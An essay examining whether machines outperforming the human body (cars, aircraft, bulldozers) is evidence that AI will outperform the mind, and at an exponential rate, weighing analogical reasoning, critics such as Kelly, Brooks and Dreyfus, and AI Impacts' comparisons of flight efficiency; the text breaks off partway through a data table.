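# Do machines that outperform the human body show that AI will outperform the mind, and at an exponential rate?

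## The argument from tools to minds

The argument from tools starts with machines that do physical work. A car outruns every animal on legs, and an airliner flies faster and carries more than any bird. Some people infer from such cases that artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds machines for tasks that take thought when people do them, will produce machines that outperform human minds. Many of them also expect exponential progress, in which performance grows by a constant percentage per unit of time and so doubles at regular intervals.

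The usual reply, the category-mismatch objection, is that moving a body and thinking are such different kinds of activity that success at one is no evidence about the other.

Supporters and critics often argue about different things because the argument combines four claims about machines surpassing minds: whether they can (possibility), by how much (margin), when (date), and how fast they will improve before then (rate). A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and each needs its own evidence.

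### Versions old and new

AISafety.info's *Human level is not the limit*, an article for newcomers to AI safety, opens with a current version of the argument. It moves from skyscrapers, "bulldozers that are much stronger, and airplanes that are much faster" to the claim that "machines can eventually become much more capable at general cognitive problem-solving". The claim is that machines can outperform the mind by a wide margin, with no date or rate given. The article also relies little on the comparison with tools. Most of it lists differences between brains and computers, which would hold without that comparison.

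Other writers use flight to make different points. Lemire (2015) recalls that birds seemed slightly magical until two bicycle repairmen built an airplane, and suggests that the human brain may also turn out to be ordinary. His point is about mystery, so it bears only on whether AI could outperform the mind, not whether it will or how fast. A satire by Guzey uses the comparison to mock AI sceptics. Its narrator complains that no plane could survive the conditions a hummingbird flies in, and that aircraft flap their wings too slowly. The joke works because readers know these measures are irrelevant, but it also raises a real difficulty, since whether a machine outperforms an animal depends on the measure chosen.

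The argument from tools to minds is about as old as AI research. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) asked why machines should not surpass the brain as they had long surpassed muscle. The Romans needed great strength for their engineering works and, he supposed, sometimes thought of breeding stronger slaves. Breeding was a dead end, because the large gains came later from outside the body, with Watt's steam engine. By the 1950s a workman could control a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one, a ratio of ten thousand to one. Ashby applied this ratio to intelligence, multiplying the average IQ of 100 by ten thousand to get an IQ of a million. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* presented the idea to general readers by comparison with a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power.

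The comparison with horsepower does not support an IQ of a million, because the two units measure different things. Horsepower has a true zero, so ten thousand times as much is a definite amount of work per second, but an IQ score only shows where a person stands among other people. On the scale of the psychologist David Wechsler, whose distribution Ashby printed, every 15 points above 100 is one standard deviation. A score of 200 would be rarer than one person in ten billion, and a score of a million corresponds to no position in any population. Ashby also took the empty right-hand end of that distribution as a sign that human intellect has a limit. It may have one, but that end is empty partly because of how psychologists build the scale.

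Ashby had a better argument than the ratio because he proposed a mechanism. He treated intelligence as the power to select a right answer from many wrong ones. Producing candidate answers is easy. He coded a short trigonometric equation as 73 binary digits and calculated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. The collisions also produce every wrong variant, and mathematicians are distinguished by their ability to reject those.

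A small selection can set off a larger one, much as a stoker with ordinary muscles shovels the coal that powers a factory. A man who chooses between the only two plumbers he knows makes a one-bit selection, and his secretary then makes a 15.6-bit selection by looking up the number in a directory of 50,000. Ashby gave his own machine, the homeostat, as a working example. It tried settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until four needles came to rest at their central positions, and Ashby had not foreseen which settings would work.

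Ashby's mechanism gives a reason to think that a machine can select better than the person who built it, which the comparison of horsepower does not. But each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so a machine that tried a billion random messages a second would need about 300,000 years, on average, to find a particular 73-bit message. Ashby discussed ways around this problem. His mechanism supports only the possibility of such a machine, and the speed of progress depends on how well those ways work.

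### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy infers that a new case shares a feature of a known one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives it two premises: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q. The conclusion is that T also has Q, or something similar. This conclusion can be false even when both premises are true.

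The philosopher Thomas Reid gave a standard example of argument by analogy in 1785. He noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too have inhabitants. The similarities are real, but nobody has confirmed life on any of those planets.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced two terms that help identify the problem. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two cases. Vertical relations are the connections, above all causal ones, among the features within one case. Reid had many horizontal similarities, but little reason to think that a moon or a daily rotation makes the Earth habitable. He therefore lacked the vertical relation that could have supported an inference to life on Mars. Psychologists describe everyday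 reasoning in similar terms. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) explains that people project a feature onto the new case when that feature connects to the structure both cases share.

In the argument from tools, the source is machines for physical work and the target is machines for mental work. A table in Hesse's style lists what each side contains.

| | Physical work (source) | Mental work (target) |
|---|---|---|
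| Likeness | Evolution produced the organs: legs, wings, muscles | Evolution produced the organ: the brain |
| Likeness | People want the work done and will pay for it | People want the work done and will pay for it |
| Likeness | The organs have limits, such as food supply and body size, that engineers can escape | The organ has limits, such as energy and skull size, that engineers can escape |
| Difference | Speed, load and power have agreed units | Intelligence has no agreed unit |
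| Difference | A vehicle does not design the next vehicle | An AI system may help to design the next one |
| Inferred feature | Machines surpassed the organs | Machines will surpass the organ |

Only the row on limits could support the conclusion. If cars beat legs because an engine can burn fuel that no stomach could digest and a wheel needs no blood supply, then a computer could beat a brain by avoiding similar biological limits. But if cars beat legs for a reason that applies only to motion, the other similarities count for as little as Reid's moons.

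How much support the analogy must provide also depends on the strength of the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an analogy can make a conclusion plausible. In the probabilistic sense, each relevant likeness raises the conclusion's probability. In the modal sense, the analogy gives grounds for investigating an idea, without assigning it a probability. Darwin thought that his analogy between the breeding of domestic animals and natural selection made his hypothesis probable in "some very slight degree", and he then tested the hypothesis against a large body of facts. Citing airliners as a reason to investigate superhuman AI is a similarly modest use of analogy. Anyone who cites them to support a forecast needs the probabilistic sense, and needs to say how much the probability rises.

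### What each claim needs

Of the claims about AI drawn from the record of vehicles, the claim that AI could outperform the mind needs the fewest additional premises. It needs only one, that thinking, like moving, is a task a machine can do by its own means, free of at least some of the brain's limits.

Estimating how far AI will outperform the mind requires a common measure of performance and a reason to expect the ratio to carry over from tools to minds. Ashby's calculation had neither. Many tasks also have a ceiling. AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, observes that people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that somebody who picks lunch from a menu gets most of the available value. A machine might do these things faster or more cheaply, but it cannot do them much better. The board game Go, by contrast, left ample room to improve on human play. Even a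 machine that surpassed people at every task with room for improvement would therefore do so by very different margins, and no single figure such as "ten thousand times" could describe its advantage.

Predicting when AI will reach human-level intelligence requires knowing how far it has come and estimating how far it has left to go. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likes the comparison with flight and likens today's AI to the airplanes of 1910, which were dangerous and whose technology later changed radically. He compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement in airplanes will make possible. Brooks and an optimist can therefore agree on the history of aviation and still disagree about AI by decades or more, because that history doesn't establish which achievement in flight corresponds to human-level intelligence.

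Careful forecasters ask separately when AI will outperform the mind and by how much. Alexander Kruel did this in interviews he published between 2011 and 2013 on the discussion forum LessWrong, where they are listed under *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. He asked people for the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He then asked how much harder it would be to go beyond that level.

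Establishing a rate of progress requires measurements taken along the way. An airliner outflies a bird, but this shows only the result of development, which could have been reached at many different rates. In an essay against the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind it. The first was an exponential rate, and the building of general-purpose intelligence was a separate one. He held that no evidence supported any of the five. Researchers have since published many measurements of AI progress, so his conclusion needs revisiting, but he was right to list the assumptions separately.

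The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Chalmers adopts this premise in *The Singularity*, and it has no counterpart in vehicles. If AI develops this way, its rate of improvement comes from feedback between AI and research, and the speed at which trains improved is a poor guide to it.

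### What "exponential" means

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same percentage of its current size in each unit of time, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means "very fast". A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows at a continuous rate k reaches x₀e^(kt) after a time t. Its doubling time is ln(2)/k, or about 0.693/k. Growth of 3% a year and growth of 100% a year are both exponential, with doubling times of about 23 years and one year respectively.

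Few quantities grow exponentially for ever. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off near a limit. The table compares two imaginary technologies, one with no limit on its performance and one with a limit of 100. Both start at 1 and at first double about once a year.

| Years | Exponential growth | S-curve with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
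| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

After two years the curves differ by 3%, less than the error in most measurements of technology, so an observer could not tell which curve the technology was on. By the tenth year one figure is eleven times the other.

Suppose that human performance on this scale is 50. The exponential technology passes it after 5.6 years and the S-curve after 6.6. A third technology, which gains a steady 5 points a year and is never exponential, passes it after 9.8 years. The machine surpasses the human in all three cases, so we cannot infer the kind of growth from the fact that a machine has surpassed an organ. If human performance is 120, the S-curve never reaches it, even though its early growth is almost exponential. A period of exponential growth therefore does not guarantee that machines will overtake people. Showing that transport improved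 exponentially requires year-by-year growth figures.

### A version in six premises

The most explicit form of the argument comes from an online debate that followed one of Kruel's interviews. One participant spelled it out in six premises and attached a confidence to each:

1. Over the last hundred years people have built systems to achieve certain goals, which one may call technology (almost certain).
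2. At least some technology achieves its goals far better than the nearest thing that evolution produced. Machines for moving freight, for example, carry more of it, further and faster, than animals do (almost certain).
3. Evolution would have needed thousands of years to develop equally capable systems (at least 0.99).
4. Human intelligence is the main cause of that technology, as opposed to human muscle, for instance (about 0.9).
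5. Technology that does what human intelligence does when it develops technology is possible in principle (at least 0.99).
6. Such machines, once built, will be much better at developing technology than human intelligence is (at least 0.95).

Each confidence assumes that the relevant earlier premises hold, so we can multiply them, and 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95 is about 0.84. The participant put the result at above 0.8. The conclusion is that people could in principle develop systems much more capable of producing new technology than people are. This is a claim about possibility, with a margin given only loosely as "much" and no date or rate. The third premise compares the speed of engineering with the speed of evolution, but it doesn't specify whether engineering itself speeds up, slows down or keeps an even pace.

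The product is a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, even on the participant's own figures. The conclusion follows from premises 5 and 6 alone, which together have a probability of 0.94. The first four premises support those two, but the conclusion could still be true if one of the four were false. For example, machines that develop technology might be possible even if human intelligence were only a minor cause of the railways.

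The weak point is the step from premise 2 to premise 6. Premise 2 is about "some" technology, so a single freight train is enough to make it true. Premise 6 is about one particular technology that nobody had built, and the participant held it with a confidence of 0.95. Getting from one to the other requires knowing how often machines surpass the organs whose work they take over, which means counting failures as well as successes. A critic in the same debate offered bat echolocation, photosynthesis and the human gait as failures. The participant replied that they were just as confident about machines for those tasks, which is consistent but adds no evidence. Without a count, the 0.95 is a judgement about minds and machines, and the freight trains support it much less than their place in the argument suggests.

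Someone else in the exchange had doubts about premise 4. On this view, technology advances largely by tinkering and is held back by the need to build and test things, so it would not advance twice as fast if everybody thought twice as fast. This objection leaves open the possibility that AI will outperform the mind, but it reduces the margin, and probably the rate, because a machine with far better ideas than any engineer would still have to wait for test results.

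### Reasons that need no analogy

Much of the case that AI could outperform the mind makes no mention of vehicles. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He argues that humans are nowhere near a hard limit on any of these, because the human brain has very specific constraints.

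The brain has about 100 billion neurons, connected by between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, and runs on about 20 watts. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as often. Nerve signals travel at most a few hundred metres a second. Light in a communication link travels at 300 million metres a second, about a million times as fast. The brain has to fit inside the skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. A supercomputer also does not tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades, and engineers can copy and edit its software, which nobody can do with a brain.

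These ratios show that machines are free of particular limits on the brain, but they don't measure how far AI could exceed human intelligence as a whole. A chip that ticks ten million times as often as a neuron fires does not think ten million times as fast, because one tick does very little and the brain uses billions of neurons at once. AISafety.info notes that a computer could do the brain's computation in a millionth of the time, provided it also applied a million times the computing power per second.

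AISafety.info adds an argument from how the brain evolved. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and humans are just the first generally intelligent design that worked, so it would be a coincidence if they were also close to the best one. For example, the size of the human brain is limited because a baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, and a data centre has no such limit. AI systems can also be copied. Training one takes enough computing power to run many copies of it afterwards, so the first such system need not be alone for long.

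AI Impacts arranges these points into a step-by-step argument, which makes the doubtful steps easier to see. The group defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. Brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible. However, no single brain can do every task as well as the best human at that task, so the proof has to come from the whole population of brains, with each task costed at the labour of the person who does it. The group knows of no reason to think that brains are near the limit of what is possible, and machines are free of some constraints on brains, notably limited energy and the size of the head. Superhuman AI is therefore very likely to be physically possible.

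The argument must next show that people could build superhuman AI, not only that it is physically possible. AI Impacts illustrates the difference with Niagara Falls. The exact movement of its water over the last ten minutes is physically possible, since it has just happened, but nobody may ever be able to reproduce it on purpose. The group doubts that intelligence is like that, because AI systems could already recognise images and write human-like language in 2022, which suggests that further progress does not require wholly different methods. The last steps concern incentives. Superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, and its makers could probably keep a large share of that value. Social or legal costs might cancel the incentive, however, and the group marks this step as relatively uncertain. It concludes that superhuman AI will very likely appear "at some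 point", but the argument does not establish when it will appear or how fast AI will improve.

### What the analogy adds

Vehicles support the argument most at the Niagara step. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight is physically possible thousands of years before anyone could build a flying machine. People eventually built one with fixed wings and propellers, which no bird has. Such cases are evidence that engineers can build a machine that performs a natural function without copying the organ, and that demand for a function tends to produce attempts at it. The strength of this evidence again depends on the failures, which are the natural functions that people have long wanted to match and still cannot.

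Vehicles add less evidence about limits. Suppose Carlsmith's facts about the brain have persuaded someone that there is a 90% chance that superhuman AI is possible, or odds of nine to one. If the record of vehicles, taken by itself, would double anyone's odds, this person's would rise to eighteen to one, or about 95%. But the increase should be smaller if vehicles surpass bodies because engineers escape the limits of biology, because someone who has already counted the brain's limits as a reason would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

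Doubling the odds would move a sceptic who starts at 20% much further, to about 33%. But people usually start that low because they think minds are unlike other organs, and that belief gives them grounds for refusing to double the odds at all.

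## The objection that minds and vehicles are different kinds of thing

Minds and vehicles differ in many ways, and the strength of the category-mismatch objection depends on which difference it cites. Critics have relied on four. First, evolution never selected animals for the feats at which machines beat them most easily. Second, intelligence is not a single quantity like speed, but many. Third, success at narrow tasks may not lead to general ability. Fourth, a person steers a vehicle, whereas the AI that people predict would take over the steering.

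### Which differences matter

A difference between two things weakens an analogy only if it affects the feature we want to infer. *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010), a satire from the webcomic Dresden Codak, has a bird named Professor Roger Puffin tell other birds why artificial flight is a fantasy. He defines true flight as powered, feathered movement through the air by flapping wings, which excludes bats and insects. To achieve "Strong A.F.", a machine must pass the Tern Test by convincing an average bird that it is a flying bird. The test parodies Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. An airliner would fail the Tern Test but can carry people across the Atlantic, because that does not require feathers or flapping. A Boing Boing writer who called himself an AI sceptic described the piece as a spot-on critique of the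 sceptics' arguments.

Differences of this sort can even help. According to Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird*, aviation could advance once designers used an engine's turning shaft to drive a propeller, which no bird has. But until near the end of the First World War, nearly all aircraft still copied birds in having wings with a concave underside. These wings produced a lot of drag and were too thin to hold the deep beams that would have made them strong.

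In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argues that the material a mind runs on matters. A computer can in theory carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory, but real computers have neither, so he concludes that very human-like thought has to run on very human-like tissue. Even if he is right, this shows only that a machine would have to think in some other way, as he expects it to. He compares this to flying with a propeller bolted to a fixed wing, which he calls "alien flying".

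The bird satire works because readers already know that aircraft fly, so it cannot show whether a given difference between minds and machines is as irrelevant as feathers. In the 1960s Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, wrote a parody that relies on a known failure instead. Two AI researchers had declared that there was no evidence of any insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their words as those of a fifteenth-century alchemist defending the search for the philosopher's stone. The alchemist's defence is as good as theirs, although readers know that he never made any gold.

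### What evolution selected for

In the online debate over the six premises, the critic who brought up bat echolocation, photosynthesis and the human gait distrusted comparisons more flattering to machines. The critic found it unsurprising that a rocket flies faster than any animal, because animals were never under pressure to reach that speed. The critic wanted comparisons on tasks that evolution did work on, such as how much energy a bird or insect uses to carry a given weight, or how well it manoeuvres.

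Birds still outperform aeroplanes in some ways. The National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* describes the biologist Ken Dial's finding that a bird turns by dipping its entire inside wing, much as an aeroplane uses the small hinged flap on its wing. This is partly why birds can turn so much faster than aeroplanes. A bird that loses speed in a turn can die, so selection for turning well was probably strong.

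The objection therefore depends on how strongly natural selection has improved performance at each task. We can compare mental tasks in the same way, which helps the optimist more than the critic. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience, while deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to give a computer an adult's performance at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. If machines surpass animals most easily where selection was weak, they should surpass people most easily at abstract reasoning.

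Humans may also be poorly adapted to science and engineering, and no better suited to designing microchips than falcons are to reaching orbit. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written in reply to Kelly, points out that our ancestors' chances of surviving and reproducing depended mainly on how they fared within a group. A likeable person could benefit from the cleverness of others without being clever.

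Moravec also thought that reasoning works only because older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. If so, a machine without this knowledge might reason well about chess, where the rules supply everything it needs to know, but badly about a kitchen.

This objection mainly weakens the claim about how far AI will outperform the mind. If it is sound, machines should beat people by a wide margin at tasks that evolution barely shaped the mind to do, such as arithmetic, and by much less, if at all, at reading faces. It also suggests a rough order in which machines will overtake people, but not when. It does not show that any mental task is beyond machines. The critic accepted that human-level AI is possible in principle but called the idea of levels above the human one pure speculation.

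### One scale or many

Cars and horses can be ranked by speed, but Kelly sees no single scale for ranking minds. Nobody has evidence for a correct ranking of the parrot, the dolphin, the horse, the squirrel, the octopus, the blue whale, the cat and the gorilla, and a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

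Transport has the same problem, however. Flying well can mean flying fast, flying far, carrying a lot, using little fuel, turning tightly or landing on a twig, and no single score combines these. People who say that an airliner outflies a bird have particular tasks in mind, such as taking two hundred passengers across an ocean. We can likewise ask whether a machine translates a contract or plays Go better than a person without first deciding what intelligence is. Kelly makes such comparisons himself when he grants that a calculator is "a genius in math" and that Google's memory exceeds ours in a certain dimension.

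We can rank even whole minds without a common scale. If a machine does every task at least as well as a person and some tasks better, it comes out ahead however we weight the tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives this answer to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, but adds that he does not need to assume this much. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. Some abilities evidently matter more than others for who ends up in charge. The example does not show that anything could have the same advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees, an objection the critic in the online debate had already made to arguments of this type.

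Kelly also argues from trade-offs that no design can be best at everything, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialists. After two hundred years of industry, he points out, machines as a class outdo the human body at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This is a fair reading of the record of physical machines. It counts against the expectation that one AI will be best at every task, but not against superhuman AI, which AI Impacts defines as a set of systems that together cover all the tasks.

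The existence of trade-offs also does not show that humans have made good ones. Suppose a brain and a machine each have 100 units of capacity. The brain uses 60 to run a body and get along with its neighbours, which leaves 20 for mathematics and 20 for engineering. The machine has no body or neighbours, so it can put 50 into each subject. It faces the same trade-off as the brain but does better at both subjects. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues along these lines. It adds that mental abilities tend to be positively correlated among most people, which is hard to explain if each comes at the expense of the rest. It proposes counting only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world, but concedes that we do not know very well which skills those are.

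We can still say that machines may surpass minds if we compare them task by task. But "ten times as intelligent" and "twice as intelligent every year" have no meaning without a unit of intelligence. There may also be no single year in which AI reaches human level, because it may match us in different abilities at different times.

In 2017, Kelly could see exponential growth only in the resources that went into AI, not in its performance. He asked Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for predicting exponential progress, for evidence to the contrary. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each extra level takes an exponential improvement in computation and the complexity of the algorithms.

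The two descriptions are compatible. Suppose that reaching level L takes 10^L units of computation, and that the available computation grows tenfold every five years. Computation then grows exponentially, while the level rises linearly, by one every five years. A claim of exponential progress therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies which quantity is growing. Researchers have since measured some suitable quantities, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions is not an objection to a claim about one such quantity.

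### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

Dreyfus's best-known complaint was that AI researchers treated any improvement in their programs, however trivial, as progress along a continuum with AI at its end. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Mitchell repeats the comparison and finds the same assumption in claims that the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 were first steps or steps towards something much more general.

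Brooks makes the same point with aircraft, which can never reach the Moon because getting there takes rockets, which work on different principles. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he also explains why nobody can say how far AI is from human-level intelligence, which the Moon represents. If the Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether such rockets would reach the Moon. Brooks thinks we know as little about what human-level intelligence requires.

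The physics of rockets strengthens Brooks's point. On that larger planet, the speed needed to stay in orbit would also double. With the same engines, doubling the speed squares the ratio of a rocket's weight with full tanks to its weight with empty ones, so a ratio of 20 would become 400. If AI is anything like this, a modest error about how hard the goal is could lead to a very large error about when it will be reached. But it is far from clear that AI is like this, and Brooks admits that he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy that fitted them.

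Brooks (2017) thinks people mistake narrow successes for steps towards general ability because they apply to machines a habit that works well with other people, that of inferring wider knowledge from one performance. Someone who tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also tell us roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether one can eat it. The image-labelling systems of 2017 produced the same label but could not answer either question. Describing programs in human terms makes the mistake easier to make. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop at which Mitchell spoke, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. Once people describe the program as "reading", they may assume without looking closely that it does what human readers do. People do not make this mistake with vehicles, since they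 do not take a car's speed as a sign that it can also climb stairs.

The image of the Moon doesn't suit an argument that machines could never match minds, because people did land on the Moon. Dreyfus himself remarked that people eventually turned lead into gold, after they had given up alchemy and learned about the nucleus, though late in his career he doubted that AI was possible at all. Brooks, by contrast, considers general AI possible in principle, though he allows that humans may not be smart enough to build it, and he disputes predictions of when it will arrive.

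A reader commenting on Brooks's essay pointed out a weakness in the comparison. There is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, whereas there are many useful machines to build between present AI and human-level AI, and each may teach its makers something about the mind. The reader preferred to compare building AI to synthesizing organic molecules. Chemists once believed that this required a vital force, but they went on to make increasingly complex organic molecules step by step.

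The image of the tree also depends on the assumption that the tree stops well short of the goal. Whether a line of AI research stops short is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the method. Brooks notes that neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, could adapt to a small change in the rules as a good human player can. Progress of that type plausibly did not bring AI close to general ability. But his Frisbee example is now out of date, because a single AI system can label the photograph, answer the questions and write computer programs.

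Critics have a poor record of predicting where progress in AI will stop. Dreyfus argued that chess programs would run into fundamental limits, but Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for suggesting that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert's general complaint was that when Dreyfus could not imagine how an algorithm would do something, he took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Optimists have also predicted badly. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

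Guzey's satire, *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, makes fun of the demand for generality. (Guzey wrote parts of it with GPT-3 and warns that it may contain untrue facts.) The narrator calls birds the only "general flight" machines. He admires an eagle that throws a goat off a cliff and a cuckoo chick that pushes its competitors' eggs out of the nest. Because no plane can do either, he cannot see how planes would ever change war, business or travel. Planes changed all three, and narrow AI systems could change a great deal too. The satire is a good defence of narrow machines, but it is no evidence that they turn into general ones, because aircraft still cannot do what the cuckoo does.

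The objection undermines predictions of when machines will reach general ability, and any attempt to infer their rate of progress towards it from scores on separate tasks. If a monkey climbed twice as high each year, nobody could use that doubling time to work out when it would land on the Moon. The objection does not address how far machines would surpass minds once they had general ability.

### The person at the wheel

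A bulldozer does nothing useful without a driver, so the history of vehicles mostly shows people with machines outperforming people and animals without them. By analogy, we should expect people with AI to outperform people without it. A critic can accept that and still doubt that AI will outperform people by itself.

The critic in the online debate asked for evidence of problems that machines could solve but people with good tools could not. Kelly expects people and machines to work together. He suggests that people may first have to invent a new mode of thought, and then combine it with their own, to solve the hardest problems in business and science. Brooks points out that most twentieth-century aircraft had a human pilot on board, and he expects people to remain involved in AI applications for many decades.

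This objection is more fundamental than those about scales and trees because it questions what vehicles have surpassed. If cars have surpassed legs but not drivers, machines have taken over the part of transport that needs power and left people with the part that needs thought. The argument would then be using machines' success at supplying power to infer that they will outperform people at thinking.

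The best reply is that machines have also been taking over some of the steering. The New York Review of Books, reviewing a book by Dreyfus, observed that only a computer could do the calculations for landing a module on the Moon before the module got there. *Will computers ever fly alone?*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, reported that by 2020 computers could beat human pilots in simulated dogfights and land light aircraft on their own in an emergency, but it considered pilots' jobs safe for decades, if not for ever. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* also jokes about this hope, with a narrator who expects pigeons to find new work flying alongside planes and correcting their course.

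Cars allow a comparison of physical and mental performance within one machine. By 1900 the fastest cars could outrun a horse, but automating the steering took far longer. Brooks recounts that in 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, and that in 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States with no hands on the wheel. Newspapers later predicted that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020. Mitchell quotes one forecast of ten million on the road by then. That forecast and the others she lists were wrong, though driverless taxis have since gone into service in some cities.

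Machines took over the mental part of driving roughly a century after the physical part. A forecaster in 1900 who used the speed of cars to predict when they would steer themselves would have been badly wrong. Speed would also have been weak evidence that cars would ever steer themselves, although they eventually did.

The objection thus removes much of the support that vehicles seemed to give to the possibility of AI surpassing minds. But it gives no reason to think that AI cannot do so, and the arguments from the brain's physical limits never depended on vehicles. The objection also weakens the case that AI would surpass minds by a large margin, because Ashby's ratio of ten thousand to one measures how much an engine adds to a workman's muscles, not how well the engine would do without him. On the rate of progress, the objection could even favour the optimist, because machines that need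 no driver could, as Good pointed out, design better machines.

### Proving theorems and running a company

The comparison with vehicles works fairly well for proving theorems, a skill that evolution can hardly have selected for in people. A computer can check every step of a proof written out in full, so people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree that a machine has proved something. The machine can also use methods that no mathematician would, such as trying millions of combinations.

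Comparing a machine's results with people's works less well when we ask how much better the machine is. In mathematics, for example, the number of theorems proved is a poor measure, because a program can prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3 and so on without end. Running it on twice as many computers each year would double its output every year, which is exponential progress by definition but of no use to mathematicians. A list of unsolved problems, fixed in advance, is a better test, but the score cannot exceed the number of problems on the list, so the curve has to flatten even if the machine keeps improving.

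Dreyfus expected computers to do well in the areas of mathematics where a fixed procedure settles every question. Elsewhere, he thought, mathematicians depend on intuition, which digital computers would lack. For the comparison with vehicles, the difference between proving a theorem and deciding which theorem to prove matters more. A mathematician who gives a machine a conjecture is still choosing the goal, as a driver chooses a destination. Mathematics also includes choosing goals well and inventing the definitions that open up new fields, and there is no agreed way to score this work.

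Running a company is nearly all steering, so the record of vehicles is little guide to whether AI will do it better than people. A machine that sends out invoices may or may not be a step towards one that decides what the company should sell. Evolution probably did select for the skills used in persuading investors and judging whom to trust. Profit is a measure of success, but it can take years to appear and depends partly on luck and on what competitors do.

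A company also has to wait while people build and test things. One participant in the online debate saw this as a limit on all technology, and Kelly calls neglecting it "thinkism". Suppose a firm needs ten months to bring out a product, two for deciding and designing and eight for building, testing and selling. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the ten months to eight, making the firm 1.25 times as fast. The firm might gain more by choosing better products and abandoning fewer halfway. A mathematician has much less to wait for, so the same machine could speed up the proof of a theorem by a far larger factor.

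## Measured comparisons of machines and animals

The argument from tools rests on the assumption that machines outperform bodies. AI Impacts tested this assumption for flight and changed its conclusion between 2020 and 2022 because of a single aircraft.

### Flight by two measures

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines. The group wanted to see how engineered solutions compare with evolved solutions to the same problem, to better predict how AI will compare with biological minds. It used two measures. The first is the distance a flyer covers per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ). The second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass and is given in kg·m/J, so a score of 1 means that one joule moves one kilogram one metre.

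The group chose its cases informally. It began with the Boeing 747-400 airliner and two animals known for long journeys, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. It then looked for machines built to use little energy, and added several other planes for "reasons that are now obscure". It wanted to include very small drones but found no data on them. The table gives the group's central estimates.

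| Flyer | Description | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | Seabird | 2.2 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | Airliner | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | Airliner | 0.47 | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang | Fighter of the Second World War | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross | Pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel | 0.32 | 3.3 |
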